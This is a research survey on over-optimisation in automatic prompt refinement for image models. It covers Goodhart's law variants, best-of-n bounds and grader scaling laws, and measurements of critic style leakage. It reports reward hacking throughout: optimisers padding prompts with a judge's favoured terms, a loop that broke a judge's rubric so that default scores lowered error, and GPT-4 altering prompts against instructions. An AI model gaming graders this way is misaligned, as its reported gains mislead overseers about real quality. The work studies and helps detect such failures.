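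DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 by 0.0164 when the prompts were left mostly unchanged, but by only 0.0069 when GPT-4 rewrote them automatically. Rewriting therefore removed 58% of the advantage (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

Prompt length was not itself the problem. People using DALL-E 3 without GPT-4's rewriting wrote prompts 24% longer than those using DALL-E 2, and their changes in wording accounted for about half of the newer model's advantage. They could see the target image and add details that were in it, whereas GPT-4 received only their text and had to guess any detail it added.

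This system used the similarity measure only to evaluate the results afterwards. It had no image grader to give GPT-4 feedback on its wording, and it did not search for a higher score. Drift in a refinement loop can therefore have causes other than the grader, and a better grader may not remove all of it.

The effects were small in absolute terms, since even the full advantage of DALL-E 3 was only 0.19 standard deviations. Additions also do more harm in this task than in everyday use, because each user had one exact picture to match. Someone with only a vague idea might have liked GPT-4's suggestions. But GPT-4 still changed some prompts when told not to, so the comparison may understate the harm from rewriting.

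### How a critic's taste gets into the pictures

Rewriters also add details when their task is to correct a specific mistake. Li, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026), while training image models to learn from their own errors. Their critic, a vision-language model, compares a picture with the user's prompt, lists the mistakes and writes a more explicit prompt. The image model then learns to respond to the user's prompt as a copy of itself responds to the critic's version.

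In one example, the prompt "four brown monkeys" produced a picture of three. The critic's revision stressed the right number but also put the monkeys on "a mossy log" in "warm, golden sunset light".

It makes sense for the critic to write more than the correction, because the user's prompt already said "four" and replacing the failed phrase with the correct one would change nothing. Li and colleagues checked 1,341 such mistakes across three image models, and in every case the critic's correction was identical to the user's phrase. A rewriter in a search has the same problem whenever the prompt is right but the picture is wrong, because it has to change the wording to get a different picture.

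The user prompts had a median length of 10 words, and the revisions had 22 to 25. Between 59% and 74% of the revisions, depending on the image model, added a background or lighting that the user had not mentioned. The instructions encouraged this by telling the critic to restate the whole scene in new words, in the style of an expert prompt engineer.

Training on these revisions built some of the critic's preferences into some image models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew a plain background in 62% of test pictures before training and 48% after. With FLUX.2-klein, the figure fell from 51% to 40%. Qwen-Image-2512 showed no such decline, going from 21% to 23%.

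#### The sunset experiment

To trace how a preference passes from the critic to the pictures, the researchers added a line to the critic's instructions requiring warm, golden sunset light in every revised scene. The line hardly affected how the critic judged mistakes. Across 800 pictures, the critics with and without it gave the same answer to 99.2% of the questions about what the pictures contained.

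The researchers then trained the image models and tested them on prompts without the sunset instruction. A different vision-language model judged how many pictures had sunset light. The table also gives a content score from 0 to 100, based on yes/no questions about the requested items. The score is a geometric mean, so a single failed item lowers it sharply.

| Image model | Training | Pictures with sunset light | Content score |
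|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | None | 1.4% | 31.8 |
| | On the full revision | 87.1% | 31.2 |
| | With the slotted template | 1.2% | 49.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 2.2% | 19.6 |
| | On the full revision | 82.1% | 19.4 |
| | With the slotted template | 2.4% | 30.2 |
| FLUX.2-klein | None | 2.7% | 23.5 |
| | On the full revision | 85.0% | 22.8 |
| | With the slotted template | 2.1% | 25.4 |

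Training on the full revision taught the models to add the sunset but almost nothing about following the prompt. The same happened with critics that favoured cold light or a vintage-film look, where between 52% and 93% of the pictures had the unwanted style after training on full revisions.

A high content score did not rule out drift. In another method, the researchers compared the critic's revision with the user's prompt edited to describe the mistake, such as "three brown monkeys". This raised FLUX.2-klein's content score to 26.7, higher than with the slotted template, but 90% of its pictures had sunset light. None of the scoring questions covered unrequested lighting. With Stable Diffusion and the vintage-film critic, however, the content score fell from 19.6 to 11.4 because the style made requested objects shrink or disappear into grainy meadows.

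Prompt refinement can't give the image model a lasting preference for sunsets, but it can still put them in the pictures. When the researchers redrew the failed Qwen pictures using the sunset critic's revisions, without training the model, 65% of all test pictures had sunset light. With the ordinary critic, the same single pass raised the content score from 31.8 to 38.9 and barely changed the share of plain backgrounds, from 21.0% to 20.3%. By this measure, the critic's additions were fairly harmless until it had a strong preference, although Qwen rarely drew plain backgrounds in the first place.

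#### Isolating the correction with a slotted template

Li and colleagues' solution, Hindsight Twins, lets the critic describe the scene in any wording but has it leave a slot where the mistake was. For the monkeys, the template would describe a group of [slot] on a mossy log at sunset. The program fills the slot once with the correct phrase, "four brown monkeys", and once with what the picture showed, "three brown monkeys", so the two prompts differ only in the number of monkeys.

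The image model's training target is:

target = v(user's prompt) + k × ( v(template with the correction) − v(template with the mistake) )

Here v is the direction in which the image model changes a noisy picture when it follows a given prompt, and k sets the strength of the correction. The log and the sunset push the picture in nearly the same direction in both prompts, so the subtraction cancels most of their effect. This leaves mainly the push from three monkeys toward four, which the method adds to the model's ordinary response to the user's words. The value of k is larger at the noisy early steps, when the overall layout forms.

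An image model's text encoder represents each word differently depending on the words around it, so matching the words is not quite enough. Changing "four" to "three" can slightly alter how the model represents the sunset. The researchers therefore copied the representations of the shared words from one version to the other. Without this step, sunset light appeared in 4.7% of FLUX.2-klein's pictures instead of 2.0%, and plain backgrounds fell from 62% to 15%.

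They also tested whether the scenery was the cause. With Stable Diffusion and the sunset critic, they put part of the scenery's effect back into the training target, at a quarter of the correction's strength. The share of sunset pictures rose from 2.4% to 95.4%, and the content score fell from 30.2 to 28.2.

The scenery still helped inside the template. When the critic could only add emphasis to the user's prompt, the revisions stayed at about 10 words, but the content score with Hindsight Twins was 24.8 instead of 30.9. The fuller description seems to give the model clearer context for the correction.

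Hindsight Twins made plain backgrounds more common, though this was not requested. With the ordinary critic, their share rose from 62% to 76% for Stable Diffusion and from 21% to 29% for Qwen. The researchers count this as keeping backgrounds clean, but a user who wanted the image model to fill in the scenery might see it as a loss. The method also helped less with objects' arrangement than with their attributes, because swapping a phrase such as "left of" gives the model only weak guidance about layout.

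The method trains an image model, but its comparison, like the deletion test, also works for prompts. To find out whether "three separate cats" works better than "three cats", an operator can put each phrase in turn into the same sentence and generate the images with the same noise. Any reliable difference in the score then comes from the word "separate", not from something else the rewriter added, such as a sunset.

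## Why a rising score can part from the user's intent

A search keeps the highest-scoring rewrites, whatever the reason for their extra words. According to Goodhart's law, this selection will make the score a worse guide to the user's intent, but the law doesn't specify how. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimising a proxy can weaken its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

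### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. A prompt with a very high score probably makes good pictures, but luck probably raised its score too, for example because the noise samples in the run happened to suit it. The score therefore overstates how good the prompt is. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable, because every inexact measure has some error.

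The extremal form appears when a search reaches pictures unlike those the grader learned from. A grader may have learned from ordinary pictures in which more detail usually meant a better picture, but that rule can fail when a rewriter asks for feathers, flames, embers, smoke and lightning in a single frame. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a clear case from training an image model, in which the HPSv2 score kept rising but the colours became severely over-saturated and picture quality collapsed at around step 160.

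In the causal form, a feature that raises the score tends to accompany what the user wants but does not produce it. Suppose skilled illustrators tend to produce both dramatic lighting and good composition. If people prefer these illustrators' pictures, a grader trained on those preferences scores dramatic lighting highly. A rewriter that adds "dramatic lighting" changes the light but not the composition, so the score rises with little benefit to the user. The hint writer in the phoenix run similarly treated correlation as cause when it recommended artists' names. Manheim and Garrabrant also include direct manipulation of the measure, as when a teacher changes the grades instead of teaching. A rewriter could do this by adding a sign with the words "three cats" to the prompt, if the grader gave credit for the lettering.

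The adversarial form requires a second party with a goal of its own. For example, a company that supplies a prompt rewriter might use it to add its sponsors' products to the pictures wherever this doesn't lower the grader's score.

A rewriter can produce the regressional, extremal and causal forms without any aim to deceive, just by proposing varied wording and copying what scored well. The cobra effect is a borderline case. It is named after a story about colonial India, in which officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them for the money. A rewriter told to raise a score is in a similar position to the breeders, because the reward defines its task. Manheim and Garrabrant place the cobra effect under the adversarial form, so the classification depends on whether one regards the rewriter as an agent. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that the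 adversarial category is too broad and is based on agents, while the others are based on statistics. The post also doubts that the original law was about the regressional form, since random error exaggerates a score but doesn't by itself make it useless.

### How much of a high score is luck

A small calculation shows how much difference random error makes. Suppose each rewrite has a true value, meaning how well its pictures would satisfy the user, and the grader adds an independent error. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is their sum. Gao and colleagues give the expected true value of an item with a known score, which here becomes:

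expected true value = score × Var(truth) / ( Var(truth) + Var(error) )

When true value and luck have equal variances, each accounts for half of a high score on average. The best of 8 independent rewrites scores about 2.0 on average, with a true value of about 1.0. The best of 160, RATTPO's full budget, scores about 3.8, with a true value of about 1.9. The gap between score and true value grows from about 1.0 to 1.9, but the true value rises by the same amount.

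The next table repeats the calculation for a better and a worse grader. The variance of the true value is 1 throughout.

| Variance of the error | Best of 8: score | Best of 8: truth | Best of 160: score | Best of 160: truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

The worst grader produces the highest scores and the smallest real gains. Eight rewrites with the best grader give a better result than 160 with the worst. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

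Generating more pictures per prompt averages out the luck of individual noise samples, but it doesn't remove the grader's consistent biases. A grader that gives sunsets higher scores will do so in every picture.

In every row of the table, searching longer still helps. This depends partly on the normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal. In that case, score and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. An image grader with such errors could occasionally give a picture an absurdly high score for no good reason. A long enough search will find such a picture, and if the error is unrelated to quality, the picture will be about as good as one from an average rewrite.

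### How the true value can fall

The true value can also fall if the same feature raises the score and harms the picture. Suppose a string of style tags adds 2 points to the score but takes 1 point from the true value, because the style crowds out things the user asked for. In the example with equal variances, the best of 8 plain rewrites averages 2.0 in score and 1.0 in true value. Adding the tags raises its score to 4.0 and lowers its true value to 0, which erases the real gain. A search that discovers the tags will tend to keep them, because 4.0 beats the 3.8 that the best of 160 plain rewrites would average.

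*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a numerical example in which such a fault matters only in a longer search. A model has five possible outputs, and the search draws several and keeps the one with the highest score. Wahi's outputs are abstract, so the descriptions in the table are one way to read them as pictures.

| Possible picture | Share of draws | True value | Score |
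|---|---|---|---|
| Subject missing | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Subject present, details wrong | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Good match to the request | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Style crowds out some of the request | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Almost nothing but style | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The grader scores 96% of the model's output almost correctly. It makes large errors on two rare kinds of picture, and whether those errors do harm depends on how many draws the search makes.

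| Number of draws | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 160 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

The true value peaks at 8 draws. At 160 draws, the winner is worse on average than a single random draw, although its score is more than three times as high. A test of the grader on ordinary pictures would hardly reveal the problem, since the two misjudged kinds make up only 4% of such pictures.

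Wahi's second grader makes its large error on the most common output, which it scores at 0.90 when the true value is 0. The highest-scoring of 8 outputs is then nearly always that one, and the true value drops from 0.31 to almost 0 without improving first.

### Gao and colleagues' curves

As Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against small graders, its score from a larger grader rose and then fell. The larger grader, with 6 billion parameters, stood in for human judges, who would have cost too much, and the researchers called its score "gold". It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained the small graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

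They used two methods of optimisation: reinforcement learning and best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the grader picks one. The gold score followed a different curve for each:

- Best-of-n: R = d × ( α − β × d )
- Reinforcement learning: R = d × ( α − β × ln d )

R is the gain in gold score, and d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original model, measures how far the answers have moved. The constants α and β describe the early gain and how quickly it wears off, and they differ between methods and graders. The formulas imply that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, and that the reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1.

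The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000. It then predicted the results of a new experiment with n up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Larger graders had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

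Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal form, in which the answers move away from those the grader learned from. Random, regressional error cannot explain the fall, because under their assumptions the gold score would then always rise with the proxy. Their example of the extremal form is a grader that has learned to score longer answers higher and keeps doing so after extra length stops helping. The image equivalent would be a grader that does the same with detail.

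Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result, since each training step starts from where the last one ended. So the same value of d doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. A KL penalty, like the one in Promptist, had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues suspect that this depends on the training settings.

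Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality when they trained language models to write summaries with direct preference optimisation, the method behind POET. This method learns from comparisons without a separate grader. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. Models allowed to move further from their starting point often peaked after seeing only a quarter of the data.

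The gold score in Gao and colleagues' study is the output of a model, so the curves show only the small graders' errors in imitating the large one. They don't show where the large grader differs from what people want. If the study were repeated on images with HPSv3 as the gold grader, a drift toward attractive faces would count as an improvement.

### How far a search can move

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence with a standard formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this formula gives an upper bound, which can exceed the true value. For example, if a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so unlikely that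 the n draws rarely include the same one twice.

The table gives the limit in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| n | Limit on the KL divergence | Limit on d |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 160 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Increasing the number of draws from 8 to 160 less than doubles d. This slow growth under best-of-n helps explain why the "verifier hacking" that Ma and colleagues saw when choosing among pictures lowered other scores by only 2 to 3%.

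The limit assumes n independent draws from one fixed model. The RATTPO runs that paraphrased the original prompt without history came close to meeting this assumption, although the rewriter produced eight versions at a time. Those runs achieved most of the gain on the Promptist reward.

A loop that learns from its history breaks the assumption from the second round on, because the examples and the hint change the rewriter's output. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 10,000 rewrites. Best-of-n can raise the chance that the winner contains the phrase by a factor of at most n, which gives a maximum of 1.6% for n = 160. In a loop with a history, a single lucky appearance can put the phrase among the examples, and all eight of the next rewrites may copy it.

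Adding 1.2 nats for each of 20 rounds would not give a valid limit either, because the total would include the selection within each round but not the effect of the new examples between rounds. Wahi notes that limiting prompt length doesn't solve the problem, because one added line can change the output a great deal while a long passage may change very little.

### How much the grader's training data can support

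In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues published a scaling law that takes the grader's training data into account. If M is the number of comparisons the grader learned from and K is the allowed KL divergence, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as:

√( min( ln M, K ) )

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Once K is well above ln M, more optimisation brings no gain and risks over-optimisation. Only more comparisons will help, and they help very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40%.

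The experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues but used larger models. A grader with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the researchers tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest gold score. The formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation when the training labels had no noise. With the smallest proxy, however, ln M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the results support slow growth more strongly than this exact formula.

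Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising against a reward model closely resembles picking the best of many random draws from a normal distribution with noisy feedback. The calculation above with 8 and 160 rewrites is nearly the same. Their law describes the highest gain that a given amount of data can support, not how fast quality falls after the peak, and they have yet to test it with human preferences.

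In this theory, only the comparisons relevant to a given request count toward M. If all 800,000 comparisons used to train an image grader were relevant, ln M would be 13.6, well above the 4.1 nats that best-of-160 can use. If only one in 10,000 is relevant to a request for a gloomy kitchen, M is 80 and ln M is 4.4, only slightly above 4.1. This estimate is rough because the theory doesn't specify the exact constants, but it suggests that a grader can be safe to optimise for common requests and run out of useful information much sooner for unusual ones.

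### Refining text against a language-model judge

The closest experiment to a refinement loop with human ratings is about essays. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 using a written rubric and suggested improvements, and the author revised it. The loop ran for five rounds, starting from 23 real college application essays.

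The researchers also recruited 23 annotators with a background in the humanities. Three of them scored each version of an essay with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

The judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revisions, the judge's scores climbed well above the annotators' scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. The annotators' scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Their scores for depth, detail and style stopped rising after the first revision or fell toward the end.

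A second copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ratings. The gap also shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. The inflation therefore seems to come largely from their shared history, not just from using a language model as a judge. With GPT-4 in both roles, the effect was weaker and the human scores rose again in the later rounds.

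In most prompt refinement, the image grader receives only the pictures and the original prompt, so it resembles the copy that was not given the conversation. The essay result is more worrying when one multimodal model writes the prompts and grades the pictures in the same conversation.

#### Copying the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case closer to prompt refinement, in which loops rewrote the prompts of contract-checking systems to improve them. One judge, a language model, compared the system's explanation of each fault with a human reviewer's. This judge gave a lot of weight to certain terms, so the optimiser edited the prompt to make every explanation begin with a fixed passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding faults did not change.

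The test sets had only 9 to 100 cases, and Wahi reports single runs. But repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain a jump of this size.

The same trick is harder with pictures because an image grader doesn't read the rewritten prompt, whereas the contract judge read the text that the optimiser had shaped. Adding "highly detailed" can raise the score only by changing the picture. The rewriter therefore has to find wording that makes the image model draw features the grader scores highly, such as glossy surfaces or golden light.

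A software fault can also improve a bad prompt's score. One of Wahi's early prototypes used a loop to improve the instructions for a judge that rated code quality. The optimiser replaced the judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then lacked the expected ratings, and the program filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings were, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the broken prompt. An image loop could fail in a similar way if its program gave a default score to pictures that the grader failed to process.

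### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose a general account of such cases, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. They attribute reward hacking to three forces:

- **Objective compression:** the score reduces a complicated human goal to a simple number, so very different outputs can get the same score.
- **Optimisation amplification:** the search favours outputs that exploit this, because they are often a cheaper way to score well than real improvement.
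- **Evaluator–policy co-adaptation:** the grader and the model being optimised adapt to each other, and may come to share the same blind spots.

Yes/no questions about a picture are a simple example of compression, since they leave out anything the user didn't request. Wang and colleagues call the superficial traits that still count after compression "survivor features". Their examples include long-windedness in text and high-contrast artefacts in images. Style tags are an easy way to produce these features.

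Co-adaptation applies to fewer systems. In RATTPO the grader stays fixed, so only the prompts adapt. The self-rewarding model of Yang, Zhou and colleagues is a better example because it trained its own judge along with the rewriter.

The hypothesis is useful for sorting cases, but it doesn't predict how many rounds a search can run before its results get worse. Wang and colleagues overstate the case when they call reward hacking inevitable because, as Wahi points out, a single number can be enough if it ranks the outputs correctly.

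### Why an imperfect grader need not cause a decline

A grader's errors mislead the search only if they favour some rewrites of a prompt over others. If a grader gives every picture 5 points too many, all its scores are wrong, but the best picture still comes first, and the search makes the same choices as it would with a perfect grader. The error only has to be constant among rewrites of one original prompt, because the search never compares pictures made for different original prompts.

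Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, the true value under best-of-n can follow only four curves as n grows: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. With one of Wahi's two graders, the value rises and then falls, while with the other it falls from the start. The theorem does not cover a loop that learns from its history, and the curve for such a loop could turn several times.

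The evidence from training image models is also mixed. *Z-Reward* (2026) reports steady gains in a grader's scores for realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and match to the text. People preferred the optimised model's pictures in a blind comparison on prompts held back from training, so the higher scores did reflect better pictures in that case. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) found that over-optimisation occurs particularly with graders that agree poorly with human assessment. Together with the collapse under HPSv2, these results suggest that the choice of grader matters a great deal, although a comparison at one point in training cannot rule out a later decline.

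A drop in another automatic score doesn't prove a decline either, since the score may have dropped only because of added detail that the user welcomes, as Ba and colleagues argue for CLIP similarity.

The precise over-optimisation curves come from text models, and their numbers may not carry over to image prompts. Prompt refinement doesn't change the image model, so some failures that training can cause, such as the extreme over-saturation under HPSv2, may be hard to produce through wording alone. But image graders consistently give much higher scores to certain features, and a refinement loop that keeps a history can concentrate on those features faster than best-of-n.

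### The missing curve for images

No published study appears to plot people's ratings of images against rounds of prompt refinement. Kim and colleagues plot the score of the best prompt so far against the budget and also report results on held-out graders, but all of these scores are automatic. The best score so far also cannot fall, even if the pictures get worse.

Three other studies come fairly close. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026) had 75 people answer yes/no questions about pictures made in eight refinement steps and about the best of eight pictures made in parallel. Their answers agreed with the automatic grader's 89% of the time for the refined pictures and 82% for the others. If refinement had exploited the grader, agreement would probably have been lower for the refined pictures. But the study compared only final results, and eight steps may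 be too few for the problem to appear.

*Benchmarking and Evolving Reason-Reflect-Rectify for Reflective Visual Generation* (2026) follows image editing over several rounds. When an editing model was repeatedly given the original prompt and its own last picture, without any check, the results improved slightly and then dropped back by the second round, perhaps because the edits damaged parts that were already right. The trained system stopped improving after about two rounds. In the study, 23 people also rated 24 test cases, but their ratings compare different systems, not successive rounds.

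In the evaluation of *PromptSculptor* (2025), 20 volunteers wrote 60 deliberately vague prompts, rated the first pictures from 0 to 100 and counted how many changes they needed before they were satisfied. The evaluation therefore measures how quickly a system gets to a picture the user likes. The volunteers stopped once they were satisfied, but an automatic search may carry on for another 15 rounds, and over-optimisation would show up in those extra rounds.

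## Measuring over-optimisation in a run

The score that a refinement loop reports for its winning prompt reflects real improvement, luck and the grader's faults. Five checks help to separate these, listed in rough order of cost: generating new pictures from fresh noise, examining the grader's sub-scores, scoring with a held-out grader, having a language model compare the original and winning prompts, and showing people the original prompt with the pictures from both prompts.

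Comparing only the original prompt with the final winner can miss a peak in the middle of the run, so it helps to save the best prompt after, say, rounds 1, 5, 10 and 20 and check all four. If the search's own score keeps rising after round 5 while the other measures level off or fall, the later rounds were probably over-optimisation.

### Fresh noise

For this check, the operator draws new pictures from the original prompt and each saved prompt, using noise samples that the search did not use. The same grader then scores them. Ten pictures for each of five prompts make 50, about 3% of the 1,600 pictures in a full run with RATTPO's 2026 settings.

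Suppose the original prompt scored 0.50 during the search and the winner scored 0.80. If they score 0.50 and 0.70 on new noise samples, a third of the apparent gain was luck. All the prompts should get the same new samples, so that an unusually easy or hard one affects them equally.

A gain that survives this check comes from the wording, but the wording may still exploit a consistent bias in the grader.

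The later checks should also use the new pictures. The pictures that won the search scored well partly because of lucky noise, and a lucky picture may also score well with a different grader.

### Sub-scores

If the program saves the rubric's sub-scores, they can show, without extra grading, that the total rose while the image matched the request less well.

The LLM Grader results in the 2025 version of RATTPO are a good example. Kim and colleagues had the grader give an overall score as well as the five sub-scores. The table gives the results for 64 Lexica prompts, averaged over three runs, and adds the mean of the sub-scores for comparison.

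| Source of the prompt | Rewrites to choose from | Accuracy | Originality | Visual quality | Consistency | Emotion | Mean of the five | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | none | 67.9 | 62.8 | 80.1 | 83.9 | 69.6 | 72.9 | 72.5 |
| Promptist | 16 | 60.5 | 64.7 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 68.9 | 73.1 | 85.8 |
| PAG | 16 | 57.7 | 64.2 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 68.2 | 71.9 | 85.2 |
| Three random style tags | 160 | 68.4 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 85.4 | 71.5 | 75.0 | 88.4 |
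| Paraphrases without feedback | 160 | 69.7 | 67.2 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 73.9 | 76.2 | 89.0 |
| RATTPO | 160 | 75.1 | 72.4 | 86.0 | 88.4 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 89.7 |

Promptist raised the overall score by 13.3 points, but accuracy to the prompt fell by 7.3. Visual quality rose by 5.2 points, and the mean of the five sub-scores barely changed. Someone who saw only the overall score would conclude that Promptist had greatly improved the pictures.

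The overall score also understates the difference between RATTPO and a crude method. Adding three random style tags to the user's text and keeping the best of 160 attempts scored 88.4 overall, only 1.3 points below RATTPO, but RATTPO was 6.7 points ahead on accuracy.

Similarly, on 256 prompts from DiffusionDB, PAG raised the overall score from 73.1 to 83.6, while accuracy fell from 69.0 to 52.5 and the mean of the sub-scores from 73.5 to 70.0.

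#### Why the overall score rose without the sub-scores

For the original prompts, the overall score and the mean of the sub-scores differ by 0.4 points. For every method that chose among rewrites, the overall score is 10 to 13 points higher than the mean. Selection on noisy scores may cause this gap. The original prompt's single score counts whether it is high or low, while each method keeps the highest-scoring of 16 or 160 rewrites.

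The 2025 experiments used the same three noise samples in every round and for every method. Kim and colleagues don't describe a fresh set for the final scores, so the reported overall scores probably include some luck. The 2026 version avoids this by using ten fresh samples.

The best of 16 independent random errors averages about 1.8 standard deviations above zero. For luck alone to produce Promptist's gap of 12.7 points, the random error in individual prompts' scores would need a standard deviation of roughly 7 points, even after averaging over three pictures.

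The variation between runs suggests that this is possible but far from certain. The average for the original Lexica prompts varied by 0.85 points between runs, which implies an error of about 7 points for a single prompt (0.85 × √64). The same calculation for DiffusionDB gives only about 2 points (0.13 × √256). Both estimates are based on three runs.

Luck alone also doesn't explain the pattern across methods. Choosing among 160 rewrites should produce a larger gap than choosing among 16, but the gaps are about the same, and RATTPO's is the smallest. Scores close to 90 may have less room to rise, or polish may raise Gemini's overall score more than its sub-scores. Grading the winning prompts again on fresh noise, with all six scores from the same reply, would help distinguish these explanations.

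Whatever its cause, the fall in accuracy is a warning sign that is missing from the overall score. But all the sub-scores come from the same model, so its mistakes can affect all of them. Accuracy also covers only what the user requested, so adding an unrequested sunset may not change it.

### A held-out grader

The held-out grader scores the same fresh pictures against the original prompt. If the gain is specific to the grader in the loop, the held-out score should rise less, stay level or fall.

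The November 2026 version of RATTPO includes such a check. Kim and colleagues optimised prompts for DSG, with GPT-6 Luna answering the questions, and then had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answer the questions about the same pictures. In a separate experiment, they optimised for ImageReward and checked with HPSv2.1.

| Grader | Role | Original prompt | RATTPO's prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG with GPT-6 Luna | Optimised | 0.475 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
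| DSG with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Held out | 0.504 | 0.635 | 0.131 |
| ImageReward | Optimised | 0.813 | 1.191 | 0.378 |
| HPSv2.1 | Held out | 0.260 | 0.279 | 0.019 |

For DSG, about 75% of the gain (0.131 / 0.175) carried over to the other model. Dividing the two gains makes sense because both scores measure the share of questions answered yes.

The remaining 25% could come from random grading errors rather than reward hacking. Suppose GPT-6 Luna made no mistakes and Gemini answered one question in eight wrongly at random. Gemini's errors would turn some correct answers into wrong ones and vice versa, which would shrink the measured gain to 75% of the real one. Errors that the two models share have the opposite effect, since both would credit the same false improvement.

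The HPSv2.1 and ImageReward gains can't be compared directly because the two graders use different scales. The HPSv2.1 gain of 0.019 is only 5% of the ImageReward gain, but it may be large for HPSv2.1. The published averages show only that both scores rose. A fairer comparison would divide each gain by the standard deviation of that grader's scores on pictures from the original prompts, or count how often each grader scores the new picture above the old one.

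Even a large rise in the HPSv2.1 score would be weak evidence about fidelity, because both graders are preference models and may reward the same unrequested polish.

#### When two graders miss the same mistakes

Two models can disagree on many pictures and still miss the same kind of fault. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured this with human labels. It compares two ways of getting correct pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first draws 16 pictures and has a vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, pick the best. The second draws a single picture from a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on GenEval's object-detector score.

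People and several automatic judges decided whether each picture made from 398 prompts was correct. The study kept the prompts fixed, so it doesn't test rewriting, but it shows how judges assess pictures that another model has selected.

| Judge | Best of 16 minus reinforcement learning | Correct pictures passed: best of 16 / reinforcement learning | Wrong pictures passed: best of 16 / reinforcement learning |
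|---|---|---|---|
| People | −5.5 points | – | – |
| Object detector | −10.8 points | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.5 points | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −1.5 points | 90.7% / 94.4% | 33.1% / 14.6% |
| Idefics3-8B | −3.8 points | 86.4% / 92.1% | 32.2% / 17.7% |

People judged 70.4% of the selected pictures correct, compared with 75.9% of those from reinforcement learning. Qwen3-VL-8B, the study's main vision-language judge, passed 95.0% of the correct pictures from each source, but it also passed 34.7% of the wrong selected pictures, compared with 18.8% of the wrong ones from reinforcement learning. These rates give overall pass rates of 77.1% for the selected pictures and 76.6% for reinforcement learning, so the additional wrong pictures the judge accepted were enough to offset the gap that people found.

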